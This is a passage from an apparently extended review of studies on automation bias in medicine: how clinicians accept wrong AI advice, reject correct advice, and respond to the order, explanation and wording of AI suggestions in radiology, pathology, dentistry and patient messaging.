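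To separate the two explanations, a trial would need another group that gets the same wrong advice but believes it came from a human specialist. Suppose physicians score 80% with no advice and 65% with wrong advice from an AI. If they also score 65% when they think a specialist wrote the advice, the wrong information accounts for the whole 15-point loss. If they score 75%, the AI label accounts for 10 of those points. Trusting the AI more would still be rational if physicians had good reason to think it more accurate than the specialist, so the trial should also compare the two labels with correct advice.

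In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians saw the same incorrect advice attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although one experiment can't show that the source never matters.

The objection affects which remedy to choose. Reminding physicians that machines err might be enough if they were deferring to machines in particular, but if plausible wrong information from any source misleads them, they need a practical way to check it. The 14-point loss is no less worrying if the objection is right, because an AI tool can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's mistake misleads only the physicians who ask.

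### Pathologists under time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured over-reliance case by case, using mistakes made by a real AI. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumor cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

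With the AI, the experts' average error in estimating the share of tumor cells fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. One common sequencing method requires a share of at least 25%. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, the expert's unaided estimate had been on the correct side of that threshold but moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, the expert's estimate moved from the wrong side to the correct side, where the AI's estimate was.

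Switching sides to agree with the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. This can happen because most improvements don't cross the threshold. For example, an estimate that moves from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% is much more accurate, but it was already on the correct side of the threshold.

The 7% figure is not directly comparable with the mammography results because its denominator is all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Neither kind could produce a harmful switch. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, giving 140 estimates, and the experts had been right alone in 100 of these. The 38 harmful switches would then mean that experts gave up a correct answer in 38% of the cases where wrong advice could have changed it.

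Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI, because a pathologist who says 27% one day may say 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often that happens.

Participants made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. After these switches, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. The difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied so much. A 10-second timer is also unlike pressure at work, which comes from a long queue of cases. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the experiment, adds that participants may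 have been less diligent than usual because they had no clinical background on the patients.

### Errors in drafted messages

Physicians who edit an AI's draft also have to notice its errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*).

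In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the mistake in. Hospitals that count edits as evidence of review would record those replies as reviewed.

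Physicians seem more selective in live use than in simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilot schemes used few AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Simulations may encourage people to accept drafts, and the doctors who keep using drafts in a pilot may differ from those recruited for a study. But the pilots' editing rates don't show how many errors got through.

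Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so they can't say how many errors the drafts caused. A physician writing without a draft might also overlook the signs of a clot in a patient's message, but the misspelled drug name came from the draft.

### Why do clinicians go along?

One proposed mechanism is anchoring on the AI's answer, which might also explain the results from the Amsterdam dentists. Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure it by fitting this equation to the pathologists' estimates:

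Estimate with AI = constant + 0.55 × expert's earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The experts thus appear to have given the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. This is not necessarily a bias, because averaging two estimates is sensible when they are about equally accurate and their errors are independent. It would be a mistake, however, to give bad estimates as much weight as good ones. Rosbach and colleagues found that poor AI estimates influenced the experts less, but still had some effect.

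The equation may also overstate the AI's influence. It would give the AI some weight even if a pathologist ignored it completely. The pathologist's first estimate contains some random error, while the AI's figure and a fresh estimate two weeks later both tend towards the truth, so the fresh estimate will often be closer to the AI's figure than the first one was. A second round without the AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 arises this way.

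Another proposal is that AI marks narrow the clinician's visual search. Chen's team measured this and found that, on cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often with AI than without it (0.44 vs. 0.47 times a second) and for slightly less time (0.54 vs. 0.56 seconds). Dratsch and colleagues did not measure visual search in 2023, but RSNA, the North American radiology society, reported that they planned to use eye-tracking next.

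Those changes are statistically significant but only about 6% and 4%, which seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Readers may have looked at many of the unmarked cancers and decided they were harmless. To test this, researchers would have to separate the cancers that readers never looked at from those they looked at and dismissed. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that software marks changed how long radiologists looked at lesions and how much of the lungs they viewed. Its comparison with other work suggests that the effect of marks on gaze may depend on the type of image.

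A third idea is that clinicians accept advice to save effort. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues argue in *Automation complacency* (2025) that people avoid mental work when a shortcut is usually right, and that tired or rushed clinicians have even more reason to do so. The pathology experiment gives this some indirect support. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

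That scale wrongly counts any change of answer as reliance, even a move away from the AI's advice. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI figure of 60% and then says 30% scores 0.25. If experts in a hurry give more erratic answers, their scores could rise even if they are no more inclined to follow the advice. A better test of whether clinicians accept AI advice to save effort would record what they check, such as whether they open the laboratory results before accepting a diagnosis, and would vary how long the checking takes.

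Radiology residents' own reasons suggest that saving effort isn't the only reason clinicians accept AI advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents who changed a mammogram's rating after seeing AI advice said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. However, people may not notice what influenced them. Saadeh and colleagues describe a 2023 crossover study in which misleading advice was associated with nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI, yet the clinicians interviewed denied having been misled.

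Finally, clinicians may be more likely to accept wrong advice if earlier correct advice has led them to trust the tool. Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions to build this trust, and Health Imaging quotes their concern that radiologists who trust a system may start "mindlessly following" it. But every radiologist in their experiment saw the correct suggestions first. With no group that saw errors early for comparison, the experiment can't show that the order mattered. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians paid less attention because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but they did not test this either.

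*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about Alzheimer's disease, describes the only direct test among these sources of whether an AI tool's earlier suggestions affect how readily physicians accept later ones. The experiment varied the order of correct and incorrect suggestions and found no effect. A single session may be too short to build the trust that comes from months of work with a tool that is nearly always right, so such trust could still affect acceptance in long-term use.

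### Experience and training

More experienced clinicians generally accept wrong advice less often. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives the clearest comparison, because it includes readings without AI. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI findings. Some of the AI findings were false, including harmless variations in vessel shape.

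| Readers | Scans with a false AI finding rated unremarkable, without AI | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, all three groups read these scans about equally well, so poorer skill at reading them can't explain why the inexperienced readers' performance fell more with AI. These readers seem to have been less willing or less able to stick to a correct judgement. But if the readers were split evenly, each group had only three people, and one unusually stubborn expert would change the result a good deal.

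Experience gave less protection in the mammography experiment, where even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience helped most when the AI rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the others to follow those suggestions. They may reasonably fear missing a cancer more than raising a false alarm, which would make a higher rating harder to reject.

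Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, from under five years to over 15. That adds up to a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups, but only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience. Experts who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less. Those who were more confident when they could see the AI's estimate relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it made them surer.

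Junior clinicians are sometimes right to rely on AI more than senior clinicians do. If a tool is better than they are, following it will help them more often than it hurts, which fits the finding that juniors tend to gain more from AI. But their readiness to follow it also does more harm when the tool is wrong. A hospital that judged its juniors only on planted errors would miss how much the tool helps them the rest of the time.

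There is much less evidence on AI training. Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still lost 14 points when they received wrong advice. All the participants had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have lost the same amount or much more. A trial could test this by randomly assigning physicians to take the course or not, and then to receive sound or flawed advice. It would need both kinds of advice because a course that made physicians distrust everything would reduce their losses from errors but also the help they get from correct answers.

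Training in AI and clinical experience also protect against wrong advice in different ways, if they protect at all. An experienced radiologist has seen many harmless variations in blood vessels and can recognize one that the software has marked. A course on LLMs teaches that the advice may be wrong, but not which diagnosis is wrong in a given case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by the same team, tests whether a prompt at the moment of decision makes physicians check the advice. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases.

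## When do clinicians reject correct AI advice?

Clinicians who distrust AI advice avoid its errors but lose the benefit when it is right. A Danish experiment on deep tooth decay shows how large this loss can be. Drilling out deep decay can expose the pulp, the soft tissue that contains the tooth's nerve. Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of pulp exposure before caries excavation using artificial intelligence*, trained a model to predict from a bitewing X-ray whether this would happen. They then asked 25 dental students to make the same prediction with and without seeing the model's answer. The patients had already been treated, so each prediction could be checked against what had happened to the tooth.

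The researchers scored everyone on macro F1. For each of the two possible answers, "exposure" and "no exposure", F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (as their harmonic mean):

F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (2 × correct calls + false calls + missed cases)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for exposure and no exposure. The pulp was exposed in 68 of the 292 teeth. At its reported sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 83%, the model would have predicted about 42 of these exposures, missed 26 and given 38 false warnings. That gives an F1 of 0.57 for exposure and 0.85 for no exposure, and a macro F1 of 0.71. Someone who answered "no exposure" for every tooth would be right 77% of the time, almost as often as the model (78%), but would have a macro F1 of only 0.43.

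Without the model, the students scored 0.58 from the X-ray alone and 0.59 when they also had clinical information. With it, they scored 0.61 either way, closing less than a quarter of the gap between their scores and the model's. That gain could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Qualified dentists may not do better. According to *AI-initiated second opinions* (Dascalu, Ramezanzade and colleagues, 2024), two experienced dentists scored about 0.60 on the same cases, and the experienced dentists who piloted the experiment did no better with the model's help.

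*The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform* (Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment with 18 of the students. Half of them, chosen at random, first had an hour of individual training on how the model worked, how accurate it was and how to judge the distance between decay and pulp. The trained students' answers matched the model's on 83% of teeth and the untrained students' on 76%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the first experiment, students who couldn't see the model's answers had still matched them 70% of the time. Seeing the model's answers therefore seems to have changed few of the untrained students' answers, although the 76% comes from only nine people in a later session.

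We can also use the published averages to estimate how often the students were right to disagree with the model, assuming it was right on 78 of every 100 teeth.

| Out of 100 teeth | Untrained students | Trained students |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 61 | 65 |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 15 | 18 |
| Rejected the model's answer when it was right | 17 | 13 |
| Rejected the model's answer when it was wrong | 7 | 4 |
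| Student right | 68 | 69 |

The untrained students disagreed with the model on 24 teeth, and the model was right on 17 of them (71%). If they had picked 24 teeth at random, it would have been right on about 78%, so they were only slightly better than chance at spotting its errors. The trained students rejected four fewer correct predictions but also three fewer wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. The training seems to have made them more willing to agree with the model, with little effect on their ability to tell good predictions from bad.

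Ramezanzade and colleagues attribute the students' lack of trust to the model's failure to explain its predictions. But the students also had good reason to doubt its predictions of exposure, since only 42 of 80 (53%) were correct, compared with 88% of its predictions of no exposure. It would have been fairly sensible for a student to reject the first kind often and the second kind rarely. The published averages don't show whether students did this, because they combine both kinds of prediction.

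### Distrust without rejection

Clinicians can rate AI advice poorly and still follow it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) sent eight chest X-rays to 265 physicians in the US and Canada, of whom 138 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI model and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing as well as experts.

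Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI. The other physicians' ratings didn't clearly depend on the label. The label didn't significantly affect how often either group reached the right diagnosis. Physicians who rejected correct advice got the diagnosis wrong, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI does not seem to have made them reject much more correct advice.

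Gaube and colleagues suggest that the gap in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what physicians thought. The form may also have encouraged agreement, because a physician could accept the diagnosis with one answer but had to supply an alternative to reject it. The physicians saw the advice before giving their own opinion, so the experiment can't show which physicians changed their minds.

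*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that clinicians' existing attitudes towards AI predict how often they accept its recommendations. This is compatible with the chest X-ray result. Enthusiasts may accept more AI advice than skeptics do, while the average physician responds similarly to the same advice whether it is labelled as coming from AI or from a person. Some skeptics may be just as critical of their colleagues' advice.

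Clinicians may not use AI the way they say they will. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, staff in acute care said they would adopt AI tools that were transparent, fitted into their work and respected their judgement. They were responding to mock alerts, so nobody knows whether they would accept more advice from such a tool in practice.

Physicians sometimes revise their clinical decisions after receiving AI advice, as they did in Goh, Bunning and colleagues' *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, published in *Communications Medicine*. (This is not the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who had access to it.) In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight but still moved towards them. Together, these results count against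 the idea that physicians have a general aversion to AI advice.

### Advice that clinicians can't check

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of how radiologists used AI in practice at a large US teaching hospital. It draws on over 500 hours of observation across ten months, starting in January 2019. The study covered 40 radiologists in three departments, which used AI tools to look for lung cancer and breast cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases observed, and none of the tools gave reasons.

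The lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's result. When the AI marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighboring slices of the CT scan, adjusted the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist saw three unexpected marks, dismissed one and added the other two to his findings. The breast radiologists, by contrast, usually glanced at the marked area and moved on, and one said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

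The lung and breast radiologists both complained that they couldn't tell why the software had marked a particular spot, so the lack of reasons alone doesn't explain the difference between them. The lung radiologists could investigate a mark themselves on a detailed scan, and they remembered times when the software had found something real. The breast radiologists had fewer views to consult and less than three minutes per patient. After years of seeing the software mark harmless tissue, they were convinced that it added little. The study covered three departments in one hospital, so it can't establish which of these factors mattered most.

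The study also cannot show how many of the ignored results were correct. Lebovitz and colleagues describe a patient whose radiologist had called her back for more images because of a suspicious area on her mammogram. The software had not marked that area. A week later, a second radiologist looked at the new images and judged the area benign, which suggests that the software was right and the extra visit unnecessary. But nobody had followed the patient for long enough to be sure.

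Even if the software was right, the first radiologist's decision may have been sensible. Another radiologist in the department explained that if something looked worrying, the absence of a mark from the software was no reason to skip a biopsy. Missing a cancer is so much worse than doing an unneeded biopsy that the software would have to be extremely reliable before an unmarked scan could justify skipping one. The radiologist would also be responsible for the missed cancer. Economists have suggested that doctors may also reject AI advice because they fear that deferring to it would make them look replaceable, but this motive is harder to observe.

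### Partial acceptance

Treatment advice often has several parts, and a clinician can accept only some of them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they decided how to treat four patients with sepsis from real records. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw recommendations from a model based on the AI Clinician, a system that learned from past patients which doses were associated with survival. The model advised on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). For each treatment, the clinicians chose whether to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

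The researchers found four patterns of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and others relied on at least part of it in every decision. A third group accepted or overruled each recommendation as a whole. The fourth group "negotiated" by weighing the parts of a recommendation separately and following, adjusting or delaying each one. For example, a clinician might agree to give more fluid but hold off on the vasopressor until the fluid had time to work. A study that recorded advice only as "accepted" or "rejected" would misdescribe that decision.

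Agreement with the model is also poor evidence that it influenced clinicians here. For two of the four patients, its recommendations on both treatments matched what most attending physicians chose without AI. For a third patient, only the recommendation on fluids matched, and for the fourth, neither did.

Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately picked moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients. This was a good way to see how clinicians handle a challenge to their judgement, but it makes rejection look more common than it would be across all patients. The clinicians also had good reason to be wary of such advice, because nobody had tested the model on patients in a prospective study and critics had pointed out that its recommendations often depart from what bedside clinicians believe is best. No one knows the right dose for these patients,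 so the study can't show whether the clinicians who ignored the model would have done better to follow it.

### Sensible and mistaken rejection

A clinician may have good reason to reject advice that turns out to be right, such as having information that the AI lacks. A nurse may know that a patient's heart rate is high because he has just walked back from the bathroom, while a risk model receives only the heart rate.

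Another is that the tool works less well on the clinician's own patients than in its published tests. In a pilot at a Canadian emergency department described in *Bridging the Gap*, physicians said that the software handled simple complaints such as a broken leg well but made poor sense of patients with several problems at once. If they were right, it was reasonable to discount its advice on those patients, even if the tool was accurate on average. (Some of its advice wasn't rejected at all. Staff had to hand over the results on paper, and these did not always reach the physician.)

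Clinicians can easily misjudge a tool from their own experience. If a tool is right in 85% of cases, nearly one in five clinicians will see it make three or more mistakes in their first ten cases and may decide it is useless. If it is right in only 70% of cases, about 38% of clinicians will see two or fewer mistakes in their first ten and may think it is excellent. A hospital that measured the tool on a few hundred local cases could give its staff a much better basis for trusting or doubting it.

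The third reason is lack of time. Suppose a breast radiologist reads 100 mammograms a day, each with two AI marks that take 30 seconds to check, and one mark in 2,000 reveals a cancer the radiologist would have missed. Checking every mark adds 100 minutes to the day and finds one extra cancer every ten working days, or one per 17 hours or so of checking. A health service might well think that worthwhile. But a radiologist with no extra time would have to take those minutes from reading other patients' images, where they might find more cancers. Skipping the checks is then reasonable, and the remedy is to give the radiologist more time or reduce the number of false marks.

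In each of these situations, a sensible rejection will sometimes be wrong. When the Danish model predicts pulp exposure, its record suggests it will be correct about 53% of the time. Suppose the dentist also has an X-ray, which the model didn't use, showing a thick layer of sound dentin over the pulp, and that this finding is half as common in teeth that end up exposed as in teeth that don't. The odds of exposure then fall from 53:47 to 26.5:47, a probability of 36%. Over 100 such teeth, a dentist who rejects every warning will be wrong about 36 times, while one who follows every warning will be wrong about 64 times.

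But all 36 errors count as under-reliance if the dentist expected no exposure before seeing the warning. The term depends only on whether the advice was right, which nobody knew when the dentist decided. This dentist's relative AI reliance would be zero, the same as for someone who never looked at the screen.

Whether it was sensible to reject a warning also depends on how bad each error would be. If an unexpected exposure is twice as bad as an unnecessary precaution, the dentist should heed any warning with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Rejecting a warning with a 36% chance of being right is then a mistake, even though the warning is probably false.

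### What a study has to record

To tell the two kinds of rejection apart, researchers need to know the clinician's first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and the correct answer. They also need to know what the clinician could see that the AI could not, how accurate the tool was on similar local cases, what the clinician had been told about its accuracy, and how much time there was to check. They should ask for the reason for each rejection before anyone knows the outcome, because clinicians who know how a case ended may remember their reasons differently.

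Researchers can then judge rejections in groups. Suppose clinicians reject AI advice 200 times. In 100 of these cases they note a relevant fact that the AI didn't have, and they are right in 70. In the other 100 they give no such reason and are right in 25. Both groups include under-reliance, with 30 cases in the first and 75 in the second. Overall, clinicians did better by rejecting the advice in the first group, but would have done better by following it in the second. If some errors are much more serious than others, researchers would have to weight them before drawing that conclusion.

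The reasons clinicians give for rejecting AI advice can be excuses, so a panel of other clinicians could review a sample of the rejections with the same information and without knowing the outcome. Researchers must also follow up the patients for whom clinicians ignored the AI, as well as those who had further tests. If a radiologist dismisses an area the AI marked on a mammogram and nobody examines that breast again for two years, the study may wrongly record the dismissal as correct.

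For treatments such as those in the sepsis study, follow-up can't show whether a clinician was right to reject the advice, because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on the other dose. Researchers could randomly show or withhold the model's advice and compare how many patients survive. That would show whether more patients survive when clinicians have the advice and are free to reject it, but not which rejections were mistakes.

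## Do the order, explanation and wording of AI advice matter?

Developers can help clinicians tell right AI advice from wrong by changing when the advice appears, what reasons come with it and how uncertainty is worded. With any of these changes, the clinician still decides every case.

### Who should answer first?

If clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, the AI can't influence that first answer. But people dislike reconsidering a decision they have made, so good advice may come too late to help.

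In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate with a physician. One group of 27 saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and finally kept or revised their answers.

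The system could then compare the two opinions in a table that listed the candidate diagnoses, showed whether each came from the physician, the AI or both, and gave a brief critique of each based on the evidence for and against it. Physicians could question the system about any of this before submitting their final answers.

Graders scored the answers out of 19 points for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly higher than either group that used it.

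The three-point gap between the two orders is not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Its margin of error runs from about 2 points in favor of the physician going first to about 8 points in favor of the AI going first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which are the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). This was one of several comparisons, so another trial would need to confirm the result.

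The 75% baseline is also less solid than it looks, because it comes from the answers that physicians in the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI's opinion. Their rise to 82% includes any gain from looking at the case again. After seeing the AI's opinion, they improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had gone first. The researchers had told the system to ignore those answers when making its own diagnoses. Physicians who had already seen the AI's list may have tried to add new diagnoses, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, the AI is less useful as a second opinion if it repeats the physician's answers. Developers could avoid this by having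 the AI answer from the case alone and hiding its answer until the physician has finished.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because Goh and colleagues had used the same cases and scoring and found hardly any benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But the two trials recruited different physicians. About a third of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. In the later trial, a facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the whole case. Both groups in that trial had access to the comparison table, so measuring how much it helps would require another trial that includes a group without it.

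Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who said which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after a first reading.

The radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They also rated the AI as less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They seem to have doubted their answers less when the AI disagreed because they had already committed to them.

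Those who read first, before seeing the AI's advice, were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right than those who saw the advice at once. On the findings with the most reliable reference standard, their accuracy was 66% compared with 62% when the AI was wrong, and 94% compared with 96% when it was right. If we take these small differences at face value, reading first adds four points when the AI is wrong and loses two when it is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of findings overall.

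Physicians in the GPT-4 trial were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. One likely reason is that the physicians' system set out each disagreement and gave reasons, while the radiologists saw a flag and a percentage. Another likely reason is that a physician can add a forgotten test to a plan without admitting that anything in it was wrong, but a radiologist who accepts a flag has to reverse a judgement.

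Advice shown after clinicians have given their own answer can also change their confidence without changing that answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed the rating in only 9.7%. Their confidence rose far more often than it fell. No group did a second reading without AI, so some of that rise may come from looking at the same image twice.

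### Do explanations expose mistakes?

An AI's explanations should help clinicians catch its mistakes if its reasons for wrong advice look worse than its reasons for right advice. Regulators have called for explanations partly in the hope that they will help in this way. A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 trial, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* summarizes. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. For some cases they also saw an AI model's predictions, either alone or with an image-based explanation. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models.

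Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 75.9% with a standard model, or 77.4% if they also saw explanations. It fell to 61.7% with a biased model, or 63.9% with explanations. Explanations therefore reversed only about two points of the 11-point drop caused by the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance.

Jabbour told Michigan Engineering that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted patch of lung, for example, shows where the model found its evidence but not whether the model interpreted that patch correctly. Two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so they may not have known what to look for.

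Other studies of image explanations have found small effects. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, annotations on the image changed physicians' average confidence by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The wording of the source had a larger effect on radiologists, who were 0.32 points more confident when the label said that the advice came from an AI and not a person. (In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists had rated advice with an AI label lower, so people may look down on a source and still feel reassured by it.)

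*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* studied AI that identifies genetic syndromes from faces. Seeing which areas of the face the AI had used made participants' confidence fall further when it was wrong and rise further when it was right. These results hint at the effect explanations should have, but the margins of error were large, and the researchers call for a bigger study.

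### Why a good explanation can support a bad answer

An LLM can write fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. Suppose an LLM is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a physician finds its reasons convincing in 72 of those 80 and in 16 of the 20 where it is wrong. Then 72 of the 88 convincing answers are right, so a convincing explanation should raise the physician's trust in an answer only from 80% to 82%. A physician who treats it as strong evidence will accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. If the physician found the reasons convincing in only 5 of the 20 wrong cases, 94% of the convincing answers would be right, and a convincing explanation would be much stronger evidence.

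How much an explanation helps thus depends on both the reader's knowledge and the text. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students with little knowledge to draw on, who had not yet begun their main clinical training. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A third of the students had no explanation, a third had correct AI-generated explanations and a third had plausible but misleading ones.

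The misleading explanations greatly reduced students' accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. According to Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, students got 21% of the questions right without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. In the misleading group, 70% of the errors were the wrong answer that the explanation promoted, so students chose that answer on about 64% of all questions. By the same calculation, students without explanations chose it on about 20%.

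Both kinds of explanation made the students more confident, by about half a point on a three-point scale. Students with correct explanations were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but those with misleading explanations were about equally sure of both, so they could no longer use their own doubts to judge when to ask for help. In an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) call this effect of convincing misinformation a "plausibility trap".

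Correct explanations raised the students' score by only two points, which is puzzling because misleading ones drew them to a wrong answer on most questions, and a correct explanation should be about as persuasive. The misleading explanations may have pointed more plainly to a particular answer. In that case, the trial shows that students are easily led, but its conclusion that misinformation is more powerful than correct guidance may apply only to these explanations. The students' scores were also so low that many were probably guessing, and they would have had little reason to resist a confident argument.

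Physicians seem harder to mislead about things they can check by eye. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment on skin disease by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia. They compared an AI's prediction shown with its confidence alone to the same prediction shown with similar images, a heat map of the important areas or an LLM's explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, one of the researchers says that LLM explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

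The explanations did not clearly help the physicians either. DHInsights, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with LLM explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring clinicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The physicians' resistance to wrong advice may not carry over to written cases, where they can't look at the skin. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians scored about 14 points lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors in half of the cases.

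### The form of an explanation

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways for an LLM to present a diagnosis. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's best guess with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

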